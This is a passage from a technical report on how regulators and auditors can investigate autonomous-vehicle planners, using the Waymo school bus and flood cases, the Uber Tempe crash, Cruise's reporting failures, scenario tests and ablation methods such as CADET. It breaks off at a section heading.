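NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation on 17 October 2025 because of a single media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. On 3 December it sent Waymo twelve requests in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to reply and faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to do so.

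Under Item 8, for an incident without a reportable crash, NHTSA wanted all of the car's video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it, along with all video of any remote assistance. Waymo had to combine the video with synchronised renderings of the car's planned paths, the predicted trajectories of other road users, and everyone's speed and acceleration. It also had to briefly explain the decision-making behind each incident. Where the behaviour was "not fully interpretable" from the video, NHTSA asked for further views of the perception, planning or other elements that had influenced the decision.

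This is a good way to find a bad prediction. If a car wrongly predicted that a bus was about to pull away, investigators could see the predicted trajectory leave the kerb while the real bus stood still. The request is less useful for showing how the planner weighed its options. A planned path on a video shows the option the planner chose, and NHTSA did not specifically ask for the rejected options or for any scores. Waymo might have to supply them as further views if its car's behaviour is hard to interpret, but Waymo makes the initial judgement about whether it is.

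Waymo also produces the renderings, so under item 8 investigators receive only Waymo's rendering of the log. They could probably insist on the log itself, because another item covers all documents related to the incidents, and NHTSA's definition of a document includes databases and "data processing inputs and outputs".

Two other items would fill gaps in the defect reports. NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let it calculate a failure rate. It also asked for every relevant design change since 4 March 2020, with the reason and the software versions before and after. An investigator could match those versions to incidents to check Waymo's explanation that a release in August 2025 exposed the fault.

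Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo must already know whether its cars had been passing school buses all along or had only recently started. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he points out that either answer is awkward for the company. If the cars had been doing it all along, Waymo either missed it or failed to act. If the behaviour was new, Waymo's earlier safe miles came from different software and did not predict how cars running the new release would behave around school buses.

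Waymo's answers to the December request do not appear to be public. The closest available document is its reply in another case, which NHTSA (2026) opened after a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. NHTSA asked nearly the same questions in that case, and also asked where the remote assistance was located and how much delay the connection involved. The 20-page public copy of Waymo's reply reproduces the questions, but the space after each one is blank, presumably because the answers were redacted. Under NHTSA's procedure, a company that claims confidentiality submits a complete version to the agency and a redacted one for the public. NHTSA may therefore have much more information than outside researchers can check.

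Whatever Waymo supplied about the school buses did not establish what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times reported that NHTSA still has to determine the cause in its recall query of November 2026.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The fullest public reconstruction of one of these incidents comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate. Its inquiry, HWY26FH007, covers the Austin incidents, including one on 12 January 2026.

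Just before 8 a.m. that day, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

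The message record suggests that the agent's answer caused this. Footage from the street could not have shown that, and to a bystander the event would have looked like the failure Waymo described in its school bus recall.

The account does not give the car's own estimate that the signals were active, or explain how the reply changed it. Both matter. Let p be the car's estimate before the question, and suppose that agents answer wrongly with probability e, whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

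pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)).

If e is 2% (an invented figure) and p was 0.6, the probability after the reply is about 3%. If p was 0.95, it is still about 28%, and a planner that drove on would be deferring to the agent far too readily. Even 3% may be too high for passing a school bus when waiting would take perhaps a minute. An auditor would want the estimates from before and after the message, and the image on the agent's screen, since a poor or delayed picture could explain the mistake.

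The inquiry was still open in November, according to Bot Mutiny. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### What the Tempe logs showed

For an example of what investigators can do with a detailed decision log, it is necessary to go back to an older system. On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel but was looking at a phone. In its 2019 report on the crash, the NTSB used the car's data to set out how the system had classified Herzberg and where it had predicted she would go. These are the main steps:

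| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, ample time to brake. But whenever it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept treating a person steadily crossing the road as an object with no history of movement. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

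The system identified a hazard 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began to slow.

The Tempe crash involved something like the faults of both Planner A and Planner B. Poor predictions kept the apparent risk of a collision low until the last moment, and the delay then heavily favored avoiding unnecessary braking. The log showed when the delay began and ended, but not the reason for it, which the NTSB got from Uber. Uber could explain the delay because engineers had written it as a rule and knew its purpose.

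The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. Only part of the NTSB's findings came from the decision log, although the log was unusually complete.

### Log entries that separate Planner A from Planner B

The flood report that Waymo filed with NHTSA describes a car that "may slow but not stop" for water it has detected. Both invented planners from section 1 fit that description. If they logged their calculations at the water's edge, A's log would show a probability of 0.0005 that the water is impassable, a score of 0.5 for continuing and a score of 1 for stopping. B's log would show 0.02, 20 and 50. The scores are expected penalties, so each planner picks the option with the lower score and continues.

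The scores' units are arbitrary. If engineers multiplied all of A's costs by 40, A would make the same choices, but its scores would become 20 for going on and 40 for stopping. An auditor who saw only those totals could easily mistake A for B.

The probability distinguishes them, because 0.02 means one in fifty whatever the units of cost. Dividing the score for going on by the probability gives L, the cost of entering impassable water. Dividing L by the score for stopping gives how many times worse the planner rates entering the water than stopping. This ratio is 1,000 for A, with or without the change of units, and 20 for B. An auditor who thinks 20 is far too low for a fast road can therefore find B's fault from the probability and two scores in a single log.

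A's fault is harder to establish, because the auditor has to know what the estimate should have been. One flood is not enough evidence, since finding deep water is compatible with almost any estimate above zero. The auditor would have to collect many encounters in which the planner gave a probability of about 0.0005. If those estimates were accurate, about five out of 10,000 encounters should be impassable. If 200 are impassable, the estimates were too low by a factor of 40.

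A company is unlikely to have 10,000 comparable encounters with a novel hazard. If it has 50, and the true probability that the hazard is impassable is 0.02, there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none of the 50 proves impassable. A's estimates would then look fine.

The auditor also needs to know how these entries changed over time. If the probability jumped to 0.9 only when the car was ten metres from the water, the car could not have stopped in time, since braking from 40 mph takes more than 20 metres even on a dry road. The fault would then be detecting the depth too late, and neither A nor B would describe the planner well.

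### When the planner has no such entries

This analysis needs a planner that computes a probability and a cost that engineers can log. An end-to-end planner may have nothing readable between the camera images and the path. Its developer can save every internal signal without anyone knowing what the numbers mean. Researchers can use probes to look for a risk estimate in those signals, but that is an experiment on the network and goes beyond reading a record.

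Some end-to-end planners propose several paths and score each one, but the scores can be misleading. In a planner that learned by imitation, a score of 0.9 for driving on means roughly that human drivers in similar recordings would have driven on, not that driving on is safe. The same score could come from a network that never learned about deep water or from one that learned to avoid stopping on fast roads.

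A detection that people can read in the log may not help much either. Koopman expects end-to-end learning to have difficulty with school buses, because a stop sign on the side of a bus means something different from one on a post (he does not claim that this caused Waymo's incidents). A log might correctly record "stop sign" in both cases without showing whether the planner had learned the difference.

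NHTSA requests further views where behaviour is "not fully interpretable", but such views may not exist. Even if the developer of an end-to-end planner complied in full, investigators might still be unable to tell what risk, if any, the planner had assigned to a flooded lane.

### What a replay adds

Engineers can replay the recorded sensor data through the software. If they have kept the exact release and can reproduce its timing and any random elements, the replay regenerates internal signals that the car never saved. They can also run a newer release on the same data, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB's report, the company found that its revised software would have classified Herzberg correctly from about 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber was testing its own software, but a regulator with the data and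 both releases could repeat the test.

A replay shows what the network computed, but not why it learned to compute it. Suppose engineers replay Planner B's approach to the water and recover its stopping cost of 50. B might have learned that figure from a training reward that heavily penalized rear-end collisions, or from recordings in which people rarely stop on fast roads. The replay would be identical in either case because the trained network is the same.

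To repair the planner, though, engineers would change the reward in one case and the training data in the other. To find out which was responsible, they would have to retrain the planner with the suspected cause altered and see whether the stopping cost fell. That takes the original training data and a lot of computing power, which an outside auditor is unlikely to have. Asking the developers is less useful than it was in Tempe, because none of them set the figure of 50. They can say only what reward they chose and what data they used.

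### Records that regulators did not fully receive

Even an excellent log is of little use to a regulator who sees only part of it. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. A later technical review found that the system had wrongly treated the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have stayed put.

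Many Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA. When staff met regulators on 3 October, they tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. Cruise later hired a law firm, which concluded that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the full video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the meetings. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

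A clip that ended at the impact would have been genuine, but it would have shown only a car braking for someone whom another driver had knocked into its path. NHTSA's 2025 request to Waymo guards against this kind of omission by requiring video of reportable crashes to continue through any safety-relevant activity after the collision, such as the car reaching its final resting place.

Outside records can also expose gaps in a company's list of incidents. Koopman believes most of the reports come from Austin mainly because its school buses have cameras, whereas reports in Atlanta depend on someone happening to see the car. Even in Austin the counts differ. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's recall query lists eight citations from the school district, while The Straits Times reports that the district documented 19 violations. A bus camera can prove that a car went past even if the company's list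 omits the incident, but it cannot record what the planner estimated. Flooded roads seldom have an equivalent, so if a Waymo drives through deep water at night and comes out on the other side, the company may hold the only record of it.

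## Scenario tests of learned planners

A regulator who cannot see a company's logs can still stage a hazard and watch what the car does. In a scenario test, the automated driving system (ADS) drives through a specified traffic situation, either in a simulator or on a closed track. The tester doesn't need to understand the network, because the evidence is the situation and the car's response. Some regulators already require such tests before approving a vehicle.

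### From a description to a single run

A test usually begins as a sentence, such as "the car approaches standing water on a fast road with traffic behind it". The tester replaces each vague term with a quantity and a range, such as water 0 to 60 cm deep and the nearest vehicle one to four seconds behind. Choosing one value from each range gives a run that a simulator can execute. Engineers call these three stages the functional, logical and concrete scenarios. *Ozone* (2026), which presents a platform for transport research, includes a set of tests built from real road hazards, with bad weather and poor light added. The simulated car gets no warning of what is ahead.

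The range of test settings can affect the failure rate as much as the choice of planner. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two learned planners behind a braking car. With the braking set to 4 m/s², Flow Planner failed in 42% of 64 cases, compared with 13% at the default setting. Diffusion Planner's failure rates were 11% and 8%, respectively. A company that set the ranges for its own test could cut Flow Planner's measured failure rate by about two-thirds without changing the software.

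Pass criteria are harder to write for a flood than for most hazards. *SafePlanner* (2026), a tool for testing planners, records a failure if the car collides, misses an emergency stop or stays still beyond a time limit. The time limit makes sense at a green light, but at a flooded road it would fail a planner that correctly stayed put. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids this by counting a wait in a safe place as completing the task when the car ought to stop.

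### A flooded road with four variables

A tester might vary the depth of the water (0 to 60 cm in steps of 5), the car's speed (20, 30, 40 or 50 mph), the visibility (clear, heavy rain, or heavy rain at night) and the gap to the vehicle behind (one, two or four seconds, or no vehicle). That makes 13 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 624 settings. Each needs several runs, because simulators and planners can both behave randomly. Waymo's flood recall covers two generations of its automated driving system, according to the L.A. Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), so a regulator would probably want the whole set run on each.

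The tester might require the car to stop before any water at least 15 cm deep, forbid it to stop on a road that is only wet, and accept either choice for depths in between. These limits depend on how bad the tester judges a needless stop to be compared with losing the car.

Recording only a pass or fail discards most of the information. At any one speed, visibility and gap, a sensible planner drives through shallow water and stops for deep water. At the depth where it switches, its expected loss from driving on, pL, equals its loss from stopping, S. The tester can find that depth without examining the network's internals. Halving the range of depths after each run finds it in four runs instead of 13, which reduces the total from 624 runs to 192, before repeats. But a learned planner may not switch at only one depth. It could stop for shallow water that ripples and drive into smooth deep water,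 so the tester should also try some depths well past the switch.

Of the four variables, the gap to the vehicle behind best distinguishes Planner A, which underestimates the risk of the water fortyfold, from Planner B, which overestimates the danger of stopping. In this invented example, the true probability that the water is impassable is 0.001 at 10 cm and rises tenfold with each further 10 cm, reaching 1 at 40 cm. The penalty for entering impassable water is 1,000. The penalty for stopping is 0.2 on an empty road, and a vehicle four, two or one seconds behind adds 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for the risk of a rear-end collision. Planner A uses these penalties. Planner B multiplies the rear-end part by about 62, which gives the stopping penalty of 50 from section 1 when the gap is one second. The table shows the depth at which each planner switches from driving on to stopping.

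| Vehicle behind | Sound planner | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 cm | 19 cm | 3 cm |
| 4 seconds | 5 cm | 21 cm | 18 cm |
| 2 seconds | 7 cm | 23 cm | 23 cm |
| 1 second | 10 cm | 26 cm | 27 cm |

A and B behave almost identically when a vehicle is one or two seconds behind. On an empty road, B behaves exactly like the sound planner, while A still drives into 19 cm of water. A's switching depth is 16 cm too high whatever the traffic, but B's changes by 24 cm with traffic when it should change by 7 cm.

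Adding a lorry behind the car works because it makes stopping more dangerous without changing the water. Speed and visibility are less helpful, since each affects both how well the flood can be assessed and how dangerous it is to stop. Heavy rain hides the water and makes it harder for the driver behind to see the brake lights. A faster car has less time to examine the flood, and stopping it is more dangerous.

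The simulated driver behind also has to react realistically. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a run in which a learned planner accelerated too slowly and a trailing vehicle hit its car. If the simulated lorry never brakes for a stopped car, stopping is dangerous in that simulator, and B's caution about stopping would be correct.

This sweep cannot distinguish A's fault from undervaluing the car. A planner that judges the water correctly but sets the cost of losing the car at 25 instead of 1,000 would switch at exactly the same depths as A, because the choice depends only on the product of p and L. Testing a different hazard might separate the two faults. At a clearly visible hole in the road, A should stop if it misjudges only water, whereas a planner that undervalues the car would take too much risk there as well.

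### Why open-loop scores mislead

All of this assumes a closed-loop test, in which the planner's actions change what happens next. Open-loop tests take fewer resources. They give the planner a recorded drive and measure how far its planned path is from the one the human driver took, usually as an average distance in metres over the next three seconds.

A planner can score well on recorded driving even if it would never brake for a hazard itself. If a driver sees a flood from far off and brakes gently, at 1 m/s², a planner that always plans to start braking in half a second will be 0.4 m off after one second, 0.9 m after two and 1.4 m after three, an average of about 0.9 m. That would be a respectable score, since UniAD, a well-known end-to-end planner, averages 0.947 m on nuScenes, a standard set of recordings. But in the recording the human driver does the braking, and the planner starts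 every frame at the human's lower speed. On a real road, where it makes a new plan several times a second, the planner would put off braking each time and drive into the water.

Guan and colleagues give four general reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. An open-loop test examines the planner only in positions that a human driver reached. It often penalises valid alternatives, such as stopping ten metres earlier. It usually has no road users who respond to the planner and no penalty for breaking rules. Closed-loop results also depend on details of the simulator and the car's controls that no recording contains. They add that newer open-loop scores that include safety checks track closed-loop driving better, but that some planners still rank differently on the two.

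*WorkIng* (2026) tested two end-to-end planners in simulated highway work zones and found that they drove about equally well overall. One got further by driving more aggressively, while the other broke fewer rules. An auditor of risk judgement most wants to see this trade-off between progress and safety, but an open-loop replay could not have revealed it, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

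### Closed-loop results in unfamiliar situations

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is the most carefully controlled test of unfamiliar situations. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other a changed version, for example with an animal in place of a pedestrian. The score combines how well the car drove with how often it succeeded. Across seven learned planners, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. The team also tested a rule-based driver that received exact object positions from the simulator and that they had extended to handle the new situations. It lost under 2%, so the routes were passable.

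The scenario changes that hurt performance most required unfamiliar behaviour. On routes where trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road and the car had to stop and wait, the planner PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score even though the simulator gave it the position of every object. In one run, TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed.

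In these cases the car detected the obstacle and went on, as Planner B would, but possibly for a different reason. In *PlanT 2.0* (2025), the same team had moved objects around a simulated construction site and found that the planner reacted to the traffic cones but ignored the large warning sign in its way. When *Fail2Drive* removed the cones, the planner's score fell from 100 to 0. A planner like this has learned to avoid cones, so nothing prompts it to stop when they are missing. Its failure doesn't come from giving too much weight to the danger of stopping. An auditor could still calculate S and L from its behaviour, but the values would predict little about how it would handle the next hazard.

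*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, November 2026) separates detection from planning more directly. It kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced only the learned planner, using sixteen textbook methods in turn. Each method first chooses a path, in most cases around stationary obstacles, and then chooses how to drive along it, checking the car's position at each moment against the predicted positions of other vehicles. The test ran on HUGSIM, which rebuilds real drives as photorealistic scenes and inserts cars that stand still, approach, cross or steer at the test car.

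Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner scored 32.0 out of 100 and the best textbook planner scored 41.8. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners beat UniAD's and seven did worse, so hand-written rules were not better in general. The best textbook planner's advantage was largest with stationary cars, which it hit in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. It had no advantage against cars that steered at the test car, because it relied on UniAD's predictions, which were wrong in those scenarios.

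The learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner finished the route with the same perception, so the perception was good enough and the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not tell which part was to blame. A regulator could use this method for floods by feeding the company's perception outputs to a simple planner with known costs. If the simple planner stopped at the water and the company's did not, the fault would probably be in how the company's planner weighed the hazard. The simple planner would need outputs it can read, and some of the signals inside Waymo's system are not readable.

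*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving via Distilled Planner Surrogates* (2026) points to the same conclusion. It reports that in 95.9% of the collisions of a planner called DiffusionDrive, the system had already detected the other road user. "Detected" means only that the system had registered an object. The planner could still have misjudged where the object was going, so some of these collisions may be closer to Planner A's fault than to B's.

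Overall scores need careful interpretation because they measure more than collision avoidance. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that adding simulated pedestrian hazards to ordinary scenes lowered the average score of seven end-to-end models from 88.8 to 47.4. One model's collision-avoidance score fell only from 99.0 to 86.2, but because a collision ends the run, the model also lost credit for the rest of the route.

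### Water and broken ground

Most of these tests concern vehicles and people. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also tests hazards in the road surface. It uses an image editor to insert hazards, including collapsed road surfaces, into real camera images, producing 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. The human driver's path may run through an inserted hazard, so the test does not use that path as the standard and instead checks whether the planned path enters the danger area. All seven planners entered it in more than 78% of cases. The planner that changed its path most in response to the edits still entered it in 79%, so responding to a hazard was not enough to avoid it. Hazards in the road surface were not noticeably harder for the planners than the others.

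Those figures probably overstate how often the planners would crash. Luo and colleagues did not test the planners in a closed loop, so a planner that would have braked a second later still counts as having entered.

Simulators can already model how floodwater affects a vehicle, but no public benchmark yet appears to send learned planners towards floodwater in closed loop with realistic sensor data. *Path Planning in Physically Viable World Models* (2026) reconstructed an Alaskan village from drone footage and simulated a truck crossing the same junction dry and flooded. In the flood, the truck lost momentum and could barely move.

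One reason is that it is difficult to simulate how water appears to sensors. Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026), in *FRED*, drove a car with cameras and lidar up to real floodwater at five places around Brisbane, Australia. The lidar often got no return from most of the water. They also trained a detector on camera images from one site. The overlap between the water it marked and the actual water was 87% at that site, but only 7% to 31% at the other four. Detectors tended to miss water at a distance, when a car still has room to stop, and to report water where there were only shadows. The labels mark where the water is but not how deep it is.

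A simulator needs to reproduce those missing returns. *MirrorGuard* (2026) points out that CARLA's lidar model assumes surfaces scatter light in all directions and produces no mirror-like reflections. A flooded dip would therefore presumably produce much the same simulated returns as a dry road. *MirrorGuard* simulated reflections from real mirrors by placing a second virtual lidar at the mirror image of the first, and the simulated points lay within a few centimetres of measured ones. Muddy, moving water would be harder to simulate. Radar returns over floodwater are even less well documented, and the car in Brisbane recorded no radar data.

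Waymo's simulator generates both camera and lidar data with a learned model. In February 2026, Waymo published a clip of a suburban cul-de-sac submerged in floodwater, with furniture floating by. The company has not shown how closely the generated lidar matches real returns from water.

Errors of this kind can cause false confidence, when driving is easier in the simulator than in reality, or false alarms, when simulated failures do not recur on the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, which reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. Only 61 of the studies used more than one type of measure, such as how well the sensor data matched and whether the car behaved the same way. Even those 61 did not establish which differences change a test's result.

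A track test uses real water, which removes the doubt about the sensors. It can also check the simulator. If the simulated car switches to stopping when the water is 20 cm deep and the real one at 35 cm, the simulator has created false confidence, and the tester should distrust its results for the other 47 combinations of speed, visibility and gap. Filling a basin to a new depth takes time, so a track will probably allow a few dozen runs rather than thousands. Those runs are most useful near the switching depths the simulator predicted.

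It is dangerous to put a real lorry one second behind a car that may brake hard. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe mixed tests in which a real vehicle responds to virtual traffic, which would let a tester combine real water with a simulated lorry. But a clean basin on a quiet track looks rather different from a muddy creek crossing a road at night.

### Hazards that nobody listed

The main objection to scenario tests is that a tester can vary only the hazards someone has thought of. The existing benchmarks give this some support. Of the 100 scenarios in *Safe2Drive* (2026), 75 are work zones, and the rest involve jaywalkers or road users hidden from view. HUGSIM inserts only cars.

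The San Antonio flood supports the objection less than it seems to. Waymo published its clip of the submerged cul-de-sac about two months before the incident, so someone at Waymo had already considered floods. But the furniture floating in the clip makes that street easy to recognise as impassable, whereas the San Antonio car met flowing water on a 40 mph road. If Waymo's tests missed anything, it may have been that combination rather than flooding in general.

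Automated search is good at finding combinations of settings that make a planner fail, and it does so without stepping through a grid. To save time, it sometimes uses a smaller model that imitates the planner. The search needs a check that each crash was avoidable, or its results will fill up with cases in which no driver could have done better. *Fail2Drive* uses its rule-based driver for this check. Search is also limited to the range of scenarios that the tester defined, so a program that can adjust only other vehicles will never produce a flood. Language models could suggest additions to that range. They drafted the specifications in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, but the situations were still familiar ones, such as braking, cutting in and people crossing.

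Another response is to take scenarios from recorded driving, which contains things that nobody would invent. *CriticalScenes* (2026) turns ordinary recordings into near-collisions, and Waymo says it can convert any dashcam video into a simulation with lidar. People film a lot of floods, so their videos could supply tests of hazards that Waymo's own cars have never encountered. The rarest scenes may be the hardest to use. A flood at night, for example, has both poor lighting and hidden areas, and *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) notes that either makes it difficult to produce the accurate 3D reconstruction that closed-loop tests need.

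The most promising reply is to test general caution, which doesn't require anyone to guess the next real hazard. The regulator confronts the planner with strange objects or ground, kept secret beforehand, and checks only whether the car slows down or stops when it has no good reason to think the way is clear. The test also needs harmless oddities beside the road, or a planner that stopped for everything would pass. The *Fail2Drive* results suggest that this is feasible and that current research planners would do badly. The planners mostly ignored harmless objects correctly, and many braked for animals they had never seen, particularly long-legged ones such as deer. But when the whole situation was unfamiliar, they usually kept following the lane.

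Such a test covers only hazards that look strange to the planner. *Fail2Drive* also put a wall across the road, in most cases printed with a photograph of a road. The four best planners scored close to 100 without the wall and 0 with it, and at least one of them adjusted its plan to follow the road in the picture. Floodwater in the dark can similarly look like wet tarmac. A planner might stop for every odd object on a test track and still drive into a flood it mistook for an ordinary road. A regulator would therefore also need tests in which the hazard looks normal, and someone has to think of each of those tests individually.

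## Experiments on the planner's internal signals

A scenario test shows what a planner does in situations someone has thought to stage. An auditor who can run the network can also find out which parts of a scene its plan depends on, and may spot a flaw in its planning before a hazard exposes it. These experiments act on the signals that produce the decision. A surrogate (a readable model that imitates the planner) or a planner's written reasons may not match those signals.

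### Removing one thing at a time

Ablation means removing an input or internal signal to see how the output changes. If a planner keeps a list of objects, the auditor can first run it on a recorded scene and save the planned path. They then delete one object from the list, or set its numbers to zero, run the planner again and measure how far the path has moved. Doing this for every object shows which ones the plan depended on.

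An auditor could use ablation to distinguish Planner A from Planner B without a test track. With 15 cm of water ahead and a lorry one second behind, both planners drive into the water. If the auditor deletes the internal signal for the lorry, B stops and A still drives in, as on the empty road in section 4. The auditor needs only one recording of the approach and access to the network.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, removed inputs from a research planner called iPad and found that removing the rear camera did not affect the internal features they were studying. Such a planner can't adjust its stopping when the rear camera shows a lorry behind, although it may still have learned to stop less readily on fast roads generally.

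Ablation can miss a cause when a plan has more than one. If a broken-down truck stands just beyond the water, deleting either the truck or the water leaves a reason to stop, so the path hardly changes and neither seems to matter. Training may also have included nothing like a zeroed-out object, in which case part of the network's response is to the unusual input.

### Causal confusion

Imitation learning rewards a network for using anything that predicts what the driver did, whether or not it was the driver's reason. Researchers call the resulting mistakes causal confusion. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to de Haan and colleagues (2019), who showed that imitators can rely on effects of the driver's actions, such as a brake indicator light. The light comes on because the driver is braking, so in recordings it predicts braking very well. But a planner that waits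 for the light before it brakes will never start braking, so giving an imitator more information can make it drive worse.

Current networks behave similarly. In the GTRS planner, Motzkus and Bernhard found a feature for a car close ahead that affected the planner's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars tend to queue at lights. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed all other vehicles from simulated scenes. Their planners left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. Performance dropped less in planners trained on more data.

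A planner could fail at floods in the same way. If the floods in its recordings usually came with barriers or a queue of stopped cars, it might learn to stop for those and not for the water. It would then seem competent until it came to a flood with neither.

### How CADET scores an object

CADET is a method for finding reliance on irrelevant objects in a planner that is already trained. It computes two numbers for each object the planner has detected. The influence, I, is how far the plan moves when the auditor removes the object, divided by the largest such movement in the scene. The relevance, ρ, is a physical estimate of whether the object could affect the car at all:

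ρ = detection confidence × max(path relevance, urgency) × class weight

Path relevance is how much the object, or its predicted movement over the next moments, overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. Urgency rises from 0 to 1 as the time to a collision shortens. The class weight is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

The relevance estimate uses geometry and no statistics from the training data. If drivers braked near mailboxes in every recording, we could not rule out mailboxes as the reason from the recordings alone. We can rule them out from the geometry, because a mailbox beside the road is not in the car's way.

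The score, which Guo and colleagues call physics-grounded causal reliance (PCR), is high when the planner depends on something that cannot matter:

PCR = I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ)

Here σ is how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and λ is the weight on that variation. An audit of single frames can't measure σ, so the last factor is 1. The method flags an object if its score is above 0.5. If ρ is 0.6 or more, the method sets the score to zero so that it doesn't flag an object that plausibly matters.

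The table applies this to the average values from Guo and colleagues' synthetic benchmark. The benchmark has 400 scenes and a simple planner with two faults that the team deliberately added. The planner brakes for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards when it is sunny.

| Object | Influence, I | Relevance, ρ | I × (1 − ρ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the path | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17, set to 0 | Protected |
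| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13, set to 0 | Protected |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Flagged |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Not flagged |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not flagged |

The mailbox is similar to the pedestrian in influence and to the tree in relevance, so it takes both measures to distinguish it from the other two. The billboard's average influence is low because it has none in rain or at night.

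In one scene, the road was clear, but three irrelevant roadside objects made the planner slow down so much that it covered only 23.0 metres. When the team suppressed the flagged objects, the planner covered 35.9 metres.

### CADET's results

Precision is the share of flagged objects that involved bad habits, recall is the share of bad habits that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two. CADET had a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.92. The next-best method, which flagged objects by influence alone, had a recall of 0.92 but a precision of only 0.34, because it also flagged the vehicles and pedestrians for which the planner was right to brake. Its F1 was 0.50.

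These figures probably overstate CADET's performance. The team planted habits of the kind the score is designed to detect, and most of the objects involved were off the road. F1 fell to 0.61 on a version of the planner with weaker bad habits. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can miss a habit spread across many objects, since no single object has much influence.

A regulator checking a repair should choose the test objects by a different rule from the one the company used for its repair. One way to check a repair is to delete the irrelevant objects and see whether the plan changes. But if the repair already deletes everything with a relevance below 0.2, and the check deletes the same objects, the plan cannot change. A crude repair of this kind scored a perfect 1.00 while suppressing 67% of all objects, most of which the planner had never relied on.

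Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, a publicly available end-to-end planner that uses six cameras. They took 81 frames from the nuScenes recordings and removed 4,016 detected objects one at a time, which took minutes on a single graphics card. Removing a relevant object changed the plan by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an irrelevant one. This is a ratio of about 9.5 before rounding, so SparseDrive responds mostly to relevant objects.

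However, the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as a typical relevant object. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SparseDrive, because each frame has about 50 objects and the largest of dozens of small effects will tend to look large next to an average. Influence is also scaled so that the most influential object gets I = 1, even on a quiet road where nothing moves the plan by more than a few centimetres. CADET then flags that object if it is off the path, so an auditor should check how far the plan actually moved as well as the score.

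When the team suppressed the flagged objects, SparseDrive's average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and its collision rate rose from zero to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that such open-loop measures cannot detect a change in what a planner relies on, which fits the weaknesses described in section 4. But the flagged objects had small effects to begin with, so suppressing them could not have changed any measure of the path much.

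### Applying CADET to a flood

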